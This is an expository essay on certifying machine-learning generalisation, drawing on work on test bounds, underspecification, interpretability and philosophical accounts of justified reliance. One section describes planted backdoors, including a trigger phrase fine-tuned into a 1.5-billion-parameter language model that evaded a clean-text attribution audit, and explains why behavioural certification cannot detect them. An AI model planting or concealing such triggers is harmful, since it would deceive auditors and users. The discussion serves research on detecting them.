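# Can the generalisation of a learned system be certified from its internal structure?

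## Background: learned systems, generalisation and certificates

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers choose its general form, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs fit the data. Spam filters, image classifiers and large language models are all made this way. Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs the system was not trained on. People usually trust such a system because of its training data and the tests it passed. Its internal structure might also give grounds for trust. This structure includes its architecture, its weights and activations, and any description of the computation they carry out. Whether it can support conclusions about new cases is a question for both machine learning theory and the theory of knowledge, because it concerns what justifies an inference from examined cases to unexamined ones.

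### How a network learns, and how engineers test it

Most current learned systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. With that function and weights of 0.5 and −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 0.5, so the activation is also 0.5. Inputs of 1 and 3 give a sum of −2.5, so the activation is 0. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes weights as the strength of the connections between nodes (units). The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, while the activations vary with the input.

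Training usually starts from random weights. It runs examples through the network, compares each output with the right answer and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to lower the average loss, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats the cycle many times. The result is a list of numbers that gives low loss on the training examples, without anyone having written a rule for the task.

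Low training loss alone is weak evidence that a model will do well on new examples. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* illustrate this with polynomials fitted to a few points. The training error keeps falling up to the ninth degree, but the error on held-out points is lowest at the fifth. Engineers therefore divide their data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set to choose between variants, such as a larger and a smaller network. They use the test set only after the choice is final, to estimate the error on future examples.

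The order matters because a team that picks the best of many variants by their test scores is partly picking for luck. In an example from the Edinburgh notes, a competitor on Kaggle, a platform for prediction contests, ranked second on the public leaderboard but fell below one of the available baselines in the final ranking, which used a second test set. Grote, Genin and Sullivan take the strict view in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a test set's statistical guarantee holds only the first time it is used.

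### Three claims under one name

What does a good test score show? That depends on which of three claims somebody means by "the system generalises".

The in-distribution claim is that average error is low on new inputs from the same source as the training data. Test sets are well suited to checking this claim. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard result that, if a model does not depend on the test data, its average loss on *n* independent examples very probably lies within a margin of order 1/√*n* of its true average loss. Making the sample a hundred times larger therefore makes the margin about ten times smaller.

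The out-of-distribution claim is that error is low on inputs from a different source, which the claimant must name. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. Under a milder shift, where no kind of input becomes more than ten times as frequent, an error rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 1%. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a learning guarantee along these lines. That guarantee does not apply once the new source contains inputs that never occurred in the old one. For example, in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), a network trains on sequences of up to 16 symbols and is then given one of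 100. According to Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, the established mathematical theories of generalisation assume that training and new inputs come from the same source, and no guarantee exists in the general case when they do not.

The exact claim is that the system's output is correct on every input in a stated domain. György and colleagues define it by performance on the worst input instead of the average one, and show that it equals worst-case out-of-distribution generalisation when the rule for correct answers is held fixed. This is because one possible source of inputs produces only the input on which the system does worst. A single wrong answer in a domain of billions of inputs makes the exact claim false, though it would barely change an average.

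An exact claim implies low error on every source within its domain, but low error on one source does not imply the exact claim. György and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and others in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, performed perfectly on fresh examples from the training source but only at chance level on examples from another source.

Researchers disagree over whether the exact claim is worth making. Freiesleben and Grote think that a universal domain generally makes little sense, since performance always drops on some source. György and colleagues accept that exactness is unattainable where only data define the right answer, as in image recognition, but they ask for it where rules define the answer, as in arithmetic or deduction. The two positions are compatible if every exact claim comes with a specification that states exactly what counts as correct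 output for each input in the domain. Addition has such a specification, but nobody has written one for recognising pneumonia, and there may not be one.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) claims that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. This is plausible for new kinds of input. It looks too strong when only the frequency of inputs changes, because the guarantee in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* covers that case without assuming anything about representations.

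### Certificates and three kinds of evidence

A certificate is a checkable claim about what a system does, together with its domain, evidence, assumptions and permitted error. The domain is the set of inputs, or the source of inputs, that the claim covers. The evidence is what has been observed or proved. If the domain is too large to check case by case, the assumptions must include a bridging assumption, which is a premise about the domain that extends the evidence to cases nobody has examined.

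Freiesleben and Grote arrive at two of these parts by considering robustness. They argue that calling a system robust means little until one specifies the range of changes it must withstand and the loss of performance one will tolerate. They also object that researchers commonly use "out-of-distribution generalisation" without specifying either.

A certificate's permitted error can mean how often the system may answer wrongly or how often the certifying procedure may wrongly approve a system. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the second meaning. It defines a certificate as a rule that asserts a claim with error probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism. The claims are about how a network computes, for example that some set of at most three components carries a certain variable. Setting α to 5% therefore limits the chance of a false claim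 about the mechanism, but not how often the network answers wrongly.

Three kinds of evidence can support a certificate. Training evidence covers the data, the training procedure and the range of functions the system could have learned. Behavioural evidence is the system's record of outputs, on tests or in use. Structural evidence is what an investigator finds inside the trained system.

Many methods use both internal and behavioural evidence. A generalisation bound, a theorem limiting error on new cases, may combine the training error with a quantity computed from the weights. Work on circuits, the subsets of components said to carry out a particular behaviour, also uses behavioural evidence. He and colleagues replaced the activations of chosen components in language models with those from a different input and recorded how often the answer changed to match that input, over 2,048 pairs of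 prompts. The components are internal, but the success rate is an average over a sample of inputs, so it applies to other inputs only under an assumption, as a test score does.

### Two adding programs

An invented example shows the difference between the kinds of evidence. Program A adds two whole numbers. Program B does the same, but first sets the hundreds digit of each number to zero. Given 47 and 85, both return 132. Given 347 and 85, A returns 432, but B still returns 132.

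Suppose every test uses operands from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of these operands, and B passes on all of them, so its in-distribution error is zero. Even the exact claim holds for operands below 100, and exhaustive testing establishes it. Now suppose the operands are drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. B is right only when both hundreds digits are zero, which is the case for 10,000 of the million pairs, so its error rate is 99%. Both programs pass every test on the smaller range, so those tests cannot distinguish them. This is a small case of underspecification, in which the available data fit several functions that differ elsewhere.

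Testing B on larger numbers may not expose its fault. For arithmetic tasks, *Tropical Attention* (2025) calls success on values outside the training range the clearest evidence that a model has learned the rule and not a lookup table. Yet B also passes for operands from 1,000 to 1,099, where the hundreds digit is zero. For example, it correctly gives 2,049 for 1,042 plus 1,007. New values expose the fault only if the tester happens to choose the right ones, and a tester who does not suspect the fault has no particular reason to choose them.

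Anyone who reads the two programs sees the difference at once, because B contains an extra line. For program A, the two routes lead to these certificates:

| Part | Certificate from tests | Certificate from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The program returns the sum | The program returns the sum |
| Domain | Random pairs of operands below 100 | All whole numbers that fit in the machine's memory |
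| Evidence | 1,000 random tests without a failure | The source code |
| Assumptions | Test pairs and future pairs are independent draws from the same source | The machine executes the language as its definition requires; the reader made no mistake |
| Permitted error | At most 0.3% wrong answers, with 95% confidence | None |

Program B can also be given the left-hand certificate, but not the right-hand one. The code certificate still depends on assumptions about the machine and the reader of the code, but it does not depend on future sums resembling past ones.

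Similarly, two neural networks may behave identically although one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts, as Lee, Liu et al. (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. He et al. trained thirty small networks to track whether a sequence of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all thirty reached 100% accuracy. They counted a set of internal units as carrying the answer if replacing those units succeeded 90% of the time. The smallest such set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

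These counts show that networks with equal scores can differ internally, but not that any of the thirty networks is a program B. Two networks can work differently and still compute the same function everywhere, so an internal difference matters for generalisation only if it changes the output for some input in the domain.

### Why a network is harder to read than code

A network is hard to understand even with full access to its weights. Anyone who has the weights can write out the network's computation as an ordinary program, a very long sequence of multiplications and additions with every constant visible. This program is exact but nearly useless to a reader, because no line in it corresponds to "hundreds digit" or any other term in the specification. Training isn't designed to produce the named steps that programmers use to make code easy to follow. The philosophers Kästner and Crook attribute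 the difficulty to networks being both complex and machine-learned, with an automated process setting the values of millions or even billions of parameters.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to supply the missing description by reverse engineering what a trained network computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects reasons why this is hard, many of them familiar from the study of brains. Networks often spread information over many units, so a unit's selective response to a category can be a poor guide to how much the task depends on that unit. Researchers can instead re-express the activations as combinations of "features", but the resulting set of features is not unique.

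A network can also encode information that it does not use. Networks trained on language tasks encode grammatical properties that the tasks do not require, so reading such a property off the activations does not show that the network relies on it. In code, it is easy to check whether a variable is used by searching for later references to it. Removing or neutralising a component (ablation) is also less informative in a network than in code, because later components can partly compensate for the loss, to an extent that varies with the input. A small effect therefore does not prove that the component was unused.

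Even when a component has a clear effect, the available data may not determine what it represents. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model in whose training texts every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron responds to these people and causes the model to use the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron could be detecting doctors or males, since both interpretations fit every training example and differ only on cases like a female doctor or a male nurse. Program B does not have this ambiguity, because its code determines what happens to the hundreds digit for every operand, including untested ones.

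A network's weights also determine its output on every input. It is still an open question whether anyone can extract from them a description that is short enough to compare with a specification and faithful to the network beyond the inputs used to find it. For a given network, domain and standard of correctness, the question is therefore which of the in-distribution, out-of-distribution and exact claims structural evidence can support, and what other assumptions are needed.

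## What test results can and cannot establish

### The guarantee from a held-out test

Testing is the natural first ground for trust, because its guarantee holds however the system works inside. Suppose a finished network faces *n* test cases, each an independent draw from one source. It gets each case right or wrong, so its errors behave like heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin, and the bias is the network's true error rate on that source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem of probability, limits the chance that the tosses flatter the network by more than a margin ε:

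P(true error − measured error > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln 20 / (2n)), which is 0.0122 for 10,000 cases. A network that gets 150 of the 10,000 wrong has a measured error of 1.5%, so with 95% confidence its true error is at most about 2.7%. The formula does not include the number of weights, the architecture or the training method, so the same margin would apply to a lookup table.

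The 95% confidence level describes how reliably the testing procedure produces a correct bound. As Grote and colleagues point out, this guarantee holds only before the test cases are drawn. The 10,000 cases actually drawn may be unrepresentative, and then the bound can be wrong for this network. A certificate from testing therefore allows up to 2.7% wrong answers and carries a 5% risk of being false.

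The bound also requires that nobody used the test cases to choose the network, though a team can relax this condition by accepting a wider margin. If it fixes 100 candidate networks in advance and tests them all, it can divide the 5% risk equally among them. The margin then grows from 1.2 points to 1.9 and holds for whichever network scores best. This calculation does not cover a team that keeps designing new networks in response to earlier test scores.

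Inspecting a network's internals may add little to such a test when the question is average error on the training source. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Only the random seed changed between runs, which affects the starting weights and the order of the examples, among other things. Test accuracy differed by up to 1.4 percentage points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test set into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so almost all of their advantage was specific to the images in the first half. After correcting for the size of the test set, Jordan estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.033 points across runs. Choosing among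 these networks by their internals would therefore barely improve accuracy on new photographs of the same kind.

Some training procedures are less stable. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, a thousand times each on a small task. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Across runs, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an even larger effect in a language model, whose score on a 1,000-item benchmark had a sampling error of ±3.4 points and varied by about twice that between training runs. A test result thus applies to the particular weights tested. If engineers retrain the network with the same recipe, they need to test it again.

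This also affects claims that one method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated such comparisons for medical imaging. They added a variance term for each method's random seed to the usual sampling variance. Only the sampling variance shrinks as the test set grows. With a seed effect of one point, a claim of superiority based on a one-point lead is very likely to be false at any test size, and only leads above about three points are safe. The one-point estimate of the seed effect may be too high, because it comes from studies with test sets of 16 to 188 cases. Jordan's analysis suggests that much of the variation between runs on such small test sets is sampling noise, which the sampling term already includes.

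### Rare failures

When a network makes no errors in testing, its failure rate can be bounded more tightly. If its true failure rate is *p*, it passes *n* independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out any *p* for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The 0.3% on the adding program's certificate is this limit for 1,000 clean tests. For 10,000 clean tests the limit is 0.03%, forty times tighter than Hoeffding's margin.

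A guarantee that the failure rate is at most 0.03% is still weak for a system in heavy use, because at ten million uses a day it allows 3,000 failures daily. A tester needs about three billion trials without a failure to show that the rate is at most one in a billion. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion trials.

Engineers of safety-critical software worked through this problem decades ago. A common target for the most critical aircraft functions is one failure in a billion hours. Three billion hours of testing would take about 340,000 years, or 34 years with ten thousand copies running side by side. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. They also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write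 versions of a program and the versions vote on the output. If three versions each failed independently on one case in 100,000, two would fail together on only about three cases in ten billion. But independence is an assumption, and checking it at such low rates would take as much testing as before.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If every failure rate is assumed equally likely before testing, then after *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of a thousand more, and 99% confidence in the next thousand requires 99,000 failure-free hours. A tester with good reason to expect low failure rates can start from a more favourable assumption, but then much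 of the confidence comes from that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other sources of confidence, including good engineering practice and models of how a system's parts combine, and found that they help, but not enough to reach the levels of dependability in question.

A neural network that answers in a millisecond can work through three billion cases in 35 days. The difficulty is knowing the right answers. An ordinary program can easily supply them for addition, but for chest X-rays, doctors would have to label three billion independent images, and they would certainly mislabel more than one in a billion. Testing can therefore establish very low failure rates mainly where a program that checks the answers already exists.

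### Networks that match on the test and differ elsewhere

All these figures hold only for the source that supplied the test cases. Whether a good score is evidence about performance on other sources depends on how tightly the training data and the test constrain what the network could have learned. The best-known early evidence comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same language model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

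On new MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs designed so that shortcuts would fail. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that predicts implication whenever two sentences share their words will get this wrong. On such swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, where guessing would give 50%. Even the best copy was therefore only modestly good at telling who did what to whom, and the MNLI scores did not indicate which copies had learned some of this skill. The copies did behave much alike on five of the six main categories of test pairs.

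The same experiment shows a limit of letting several versions vote. All 100 copies got the same 526 of 9,815 MNLI examples wrong. If copies with 16% error failed independently, even one such example would be unlikely. Some of the 526 are arguably mislabelled, but many are not, and a vote among the copies would get all of those wrong.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for underspecification in several fields. This is the problem that the two adding programs illustrate: some training runs learn what the user wanted and others do not, and the standard test cannot distinguish them. They separate it from a conflict between the data and the task. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so in some image collections the ink predicts cancer. Any network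 that makes full use of those images will rely on the ink, even after retraining.

A textbook model of epidemics shows how this happens even when the model is exactly right. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days a person is infectious. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β and *D* separately. For example, growth is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and *D* is 2. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is ill in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of *D* in the fitting procedure.

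D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural networks repeatedly with different random seeds, checked that ordinary test scores stayed level, and then ran stress tests. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% on ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Thirty copies of a larger classifier, first trained on some 300 million images, also varied much more on corrupted photographs than on clean ones. The researchers also built 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure from genes, using a mostly British group. The scores performed about equally well within that group, but their ranking there hardly predicted their ranking on people from other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135).

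The medical imaging results are weaker. The performance of ten classifiers of retinal photographs varied more on images from a camera type missing from their training data than on the standard test, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.007). Ten classifiers of skin conditions varied in accuracy across skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation, and D'Amour and colleagues present the finding as exploratory.

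The models in both studies are now outdated, but later work has found the same pattern. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that their true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The variation was more than seven times as large on sketches, though still small in absolute terms.

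*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports a much wider spread. Yang and Park trained 278 small language models, identical except for their seeds, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw coordinates, so they had to infer a map. Each model was then fine-tuned to give the angle between two lines joining cities. The cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and the out-of-distribution test questions mixed the two groups. The models' losses before fine-tuning lay within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Picking models by low loss did not help. Two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 best generalisers, about as many as a random pick would give. Accuracy on new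 questions like those used in fine-tuning was also a poor predictor of accuracy on the mixed questions.

The models' internals were more informative than their outputs. Yang and Park trained a poorly generalising model to reproduce the activations of a good one, and after fine-tuning its accuracy on mixed questions was about 28%. When they trained it to reproduce the good model's outputs instead, accuracy stayed near 7%. The two models' outputs on ordinary text already agreed closely before either treatment, so those outputs barely revealed the difference that mattered. Identifying the best models before fine-tuning is harder. A simple measurement of the activations at that stage placed 7 of the 15 best models in its top tenth, which is well above chance but fewer than half. Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with some success on two public language models of 160 and 410 million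 parameters. Evidence from the largest commercial models is harder to get because it would require training each of them many times.

McCoy's 100 networks also differ internally in a way that matches their behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and others, who found that the networks sensitive to syntax and those that relied on shared words occupy separate low-loss regions in the space of possible weights. Researchers can use these regions to sort the networks into two groups without a stress test, but to learn which group generalises better, they still have to test a member of each or know what its weights compute.

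### The separation theorem

The underspecification studies show that networks with equal scores often diverge. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that a class of checks cannot rule out such divergence, however much data from the certification source they use. The class contains every check computed from the inputs, the correct answers and the model's outputs on that source, including accuracy, calibration (whether stated confidence matches the success rate) and coverage (how often a set of candidate answers includes the right one).

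The proof constructs two models that all such checks rate equally:

1. Choose an input coordinate *v* that is zero in every case the certification source can produce. A sensor channel that stays silent in normal conditions would do.
2. Take a reliable model *f* that ignores *v*. It computes a score *s*(*x*) for each input *x* and answers "yes" if the score is positive.
3. Copy *f* and give *v* a weight *W*. The copy, *f*′, computes *s*(*x*) + *Wv*.
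4. On the certification source *v* is zero, so the two scores are equal in every case. Every statistic of inputs, answers and outputs is then equal too, exactly and not just within sampling error.
5. In deployment, let *v* equal 1 for some inputs. There *f*′ scores higher than *f* by *W*, which changes the answer wherever *W* outweighs a negative score.

Shakhovska and colleagues ran a simulation with *W* = 8. In a model of this type, adding 8 to a score of −3 raises the probability of "yes" from 5% to more than 99%. The two models made identical predictions on the certification data, but their deployment accuracy was 0.82 for *f* and 0.41 for *f*′. A monitor that uses only certification data flags both models equally often, so it detects *f*′ no better than chance.

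A second theorem covers the case where the coordinate *v* varies slightly on the certification source. The gap between the models' statistics shrinks towards zero as that variation does. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured difference in coverage was still below half a percentage point. A large enough test would detect such a gap, but smaller gaps need larger tests, much as rarer failures do.

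The result is an existence proof. Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that deployed models usually contain such a coordinate, though they note that a planted backdoor has this form. The hundreds digit in the adding programs, which is zero for every operand below 100, also has this form.

### What escapes the theorem

The theorem covers only predictions on cases that the certification source produces. Shakhovska and colleagues infer from it that detecting the bad model requires access to its structure, and that certification of closed commercial systems against this failure must therefore move to a setting where auditors have that access. The theorem does not support this inference, because a tester can give the system other inputs. A tester can expose *f*′ without seeing its weights by setting *v* to 1 and comparing the output with the output at 0. If the system reports its score, the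 two outputs differ by exactly *W*.

The paper's own structural measure is how strongly the score responds to each input coordinate. This is a property of the function from inputs to outputs, so a tester can estimate it too, by changing one coordinate at a time. The theorem therefore distinguishes sampled from unsampled inputs more than it distinguishes behaviour from structure.

Choosing the test inputs helps only if the tester can find the right ones. Thirteen queries are enough to cover each of a dozen coordinates once, but if the dormant feature is a secret phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ phrases to try. Inspecting the weights can then have an advantage over testing. A linear text classifier, unlike a deep network, has one weight for each text feature, so anyone who reads the weights can see a large one on a feature that never occurs in normal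 messages.

Two attacks in the same paper show that the usefulness of structural evidence depends heavily on its kind. In one, Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare cue in the training messages of a linear classifier that predicts which Telegram posts people will forward widely. As they planted it in more messages, the share of posts that the cue could push into the "widely forwarded" class rose from 28% to 88%. Accuracy on matching validation data also rose, from 0.73 to 0.89, so the usual check made the classifier look better as the attack grew stronger. A measure of drift in the classifier's weights rose from 0.10 to 0.18, but the compromised classifier would still have passed on this measure because Shakhovska and colleagues set the limit at 0.20.

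In the other attack, they fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and planted a trigger phrase in a fifth of the examples of one class. The trigger then succeeded 99% of the time, while coverage on clean text stayed normal. They also used clean text to audit how much each input word contributed to the model's answers, and the audit missed the trigger. They report this failure as a limit of their framework. The same limit applies to any method that examines a network only while it processes sampled inputs, because the computation that responds to the trigger doesn't run when no sample contains the trigger.

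Finding a structural difference also does not establish which model is at fault. Shakhovska and colleagues score a model's "fidelity" by its distance from a reference profile, and in the theorem the reference is *f*, which the proof assumes is reliable. If *f*′ were the reference, *f* would get the low score. Suppose *v* is a smoke sensor that stayed at zero throughout certification, and the models are used to decide whether to evacuate a building. Then *f*′ is the model that would signal an evacuation in a fire. Likewise, the correct adding program is the one that uses the dormant digit, because the specification of addition covers three-digit numbers even if no test includes one.

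## Whether justified reliance requires knowing how a system works

Testers may not know which inputs would expose a dormant fault in a learned system, which raises the question of whether anyone should rely on the system before someone understands how it works. Philosophers have debated this question mainly for deep learning in science and medicine, and they often conflate two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that inspection is necessary, meaning that people who don't know how a system computes its outputs have no good grounds for relying on them. The other is that inspection is sufficient, meaning that this knowledge provides good grounds by itself.

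### Track records, instruments and experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what entitles scientists to believe a deep model's output when they cannot check it independently. He argues that none of three familiar grounds for trust applies to deep models.

The simplest justification for relying on a model is a track record. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because many failed models go unreported and the fate of other models is weak evidence about this one. The model's own record on held-out data is more relevant, but Duede thinks it is not enough. The model may be underspecified. Many real quantities also have heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme cases are far more common than under a bell curve, so even a large test set contains only some of the unusual cases the model will encounter.

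This premise is too strong for the in-distribution claim. Hoeffding's inequality applies to heavy-tailed sources too, because answers are scored only as right or wrong. Heavy tails are a problem when the size of an error matters, since one enormous error can outweigh thousands of small ones. The premise is also more convincing when the model will receive inputs from a new source.

Scientists could deal with these problems if they could tell from examining a model when it will fail. According to Duede, epistemic opacity prevents this. Humphreys, in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person does not know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. He contrasts this with a mathematical proof, which a mathematician can examine step by step. No human can examine every step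 of a large computation.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three things a person might know about a program: the rules it follows (algorithmic transparency), how the code carries out those rules (structural transparency), and what the machine did on one occasion (run transparency). For a program that adds numbers column by column, these are the column method, the lines of code that carry a digit, and a log of the program computing 47 + 85. Engineers can usually obtain only run transparency for a neural network.

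Scientists also trust instruments without checking every reading. Some instruments work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees an electron in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. Users can rely on such an instrument without understanding the process if they have good reason to believe that a regular physical process connects the instrument to the world, and if they know the conditions under which it works. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his day could not explain refraction. A deep model runs on a physical computer, but Duede argues that its output depends on the learned function, and that no law of nature makes that function track what it is supposed to detect.

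Other instruments, such as computer simulations, work by carrying out a theory. Nobody can check every step of a simulated double pendulum, but physicists can justify the equations and mathematicians can justify the method used to approximate their solutions. Engineers know the arithmetic a deep model performs, but not the principles that arithmetic implements or when those principles apply.

Trust in experts depends on the experts having good reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem without reading the proof, because a respected mathematician wrote it and reviewers checked it. Duede, following the philosopher John Hardwig, holds that such a chain of authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. Even if a deep model had reasons for its outputs, nobody could evaluate them, so the chain would never reach such a person.

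Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep models. He concludes that the justification must be of a new kind, and he finds experiments on the models themselves promising. His argument therefore does not show that inspection is necessary, and his telescope example shows that people can justifiably rely on some processes they do not understand. He also argues by elimination, which leaves room for grounds that combine several kinds of evidence. His premise that interpretability methods show only how a model responds around particular inputs was largely true of the methods he discusses, but it may not remain true, because mechanistic interpretability looks for the general rules behind a model's responses.

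### Reliability without inspection

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) makes the fullest case for relying on a system without inspecting it. His theory, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how the retina works. Durán holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. He counts the practices of the people who build and maintain the program as part of that system.

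Under the newer definition in computational reliabilism, a system is reliable if it tends to give correct outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not arisen. A good record is therefore evidence of reliability, but it is not what makes a system reliable. Durán had earlier called the theory frequentist in an unpublished manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*.

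Further evidence comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators. Some concern technical performance, such as validation against clinical data or the past success of a similar method. Others concern the builders' expertise, the scientific knowledge that went into the system, or other scientists' scrutiny of its outputs. He compares this with trust in a microscope, which depends on the optics behind its design, the observer's skill and a community able to judge the observer's reports.

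Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used in 2020 to look for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19. It proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system combined curated biomedical data with a graph of known relations between drugs, genes and diseases, and searched this graph with a well-tried method. Other scientists objected that baricitinib could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The team largely accepted this, and further laboratory tests supported the original proposal. On Durán's account, evidence like this can justify reliance without anyone tracing how the program arrived at baricitinib.

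The theory fits how people trust most technology, and it allows for trust that is only local. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of doctors there. The theory gives no way to turn indicators into a definite degree of reliance. Durán leaves open how to weigh them and what to do when they conflict.

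Durán thinks that an algorithm which only finds patterns in data is unlikely to deserve scientific trust unless it implements scientific concepts and theories, or scientists later assess its outputs against other knowledge. BenevolentAI's builders put relations between drugs and genes into the system themselves. When a neural network has to learn such concepts from data, its builders may not know whether it has done so. They must then either rely on checking its outputs or do the kind of inspection that Durán hoped to avoid.

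### Drugs and protein structures

London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), defends reliance on opaque systems by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on evidence that it relieved pain, before anyone knew how, and they prescribe lithium on evidence that it stabilises mood, though researchers are still unsure why. Medicine also shows that knowledge of a mechanism can mislead. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats because these are a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

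Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022), reply that the benefit of a medical system depends on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs. A less accurate system that they understand may therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they don't.

A clinical trial also differs from an accuracy test, because it measures what happens to patients when doctors use a drug, whereas an accuracy test measures only whether predictions are correct. Durán discusses a case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, in which a model for predicting pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low risk. This was statistically accurate, because hospitals gave these patients different care. If a hospital used the scores to decide whom to send home, it could withhold the care that had kept these patients' risk low. A trial of that policy could reveal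 the harm without anyone inspecting the model, but a larger accuracy test on past patients could not. London's comparison therefore supports reliance on systems that have passed trials in use, which is a stricter condition than a good test score.

Duede's account of instruments suggests another difference between drugs and neural networks, though he does not discuss drugs. Aspirin acts through a chemical process that works in much the same way at another hospital, whether or not anyone there understands it. A network's weights also stay the same when it is used at another hospital, but the features it relies on may no longer be associated with the disease.

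AlphaFold2 is a better counterexample to the thesis that inspection is necessary. The company DeepMind built this neural network, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest that uses proteins whose structures are not yet public. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Biologists therefore had good grounds for relying on AlphaFold2 for similar proteins, although nobody could state the rules it had learned. They could also check important predictions in the laboratory.

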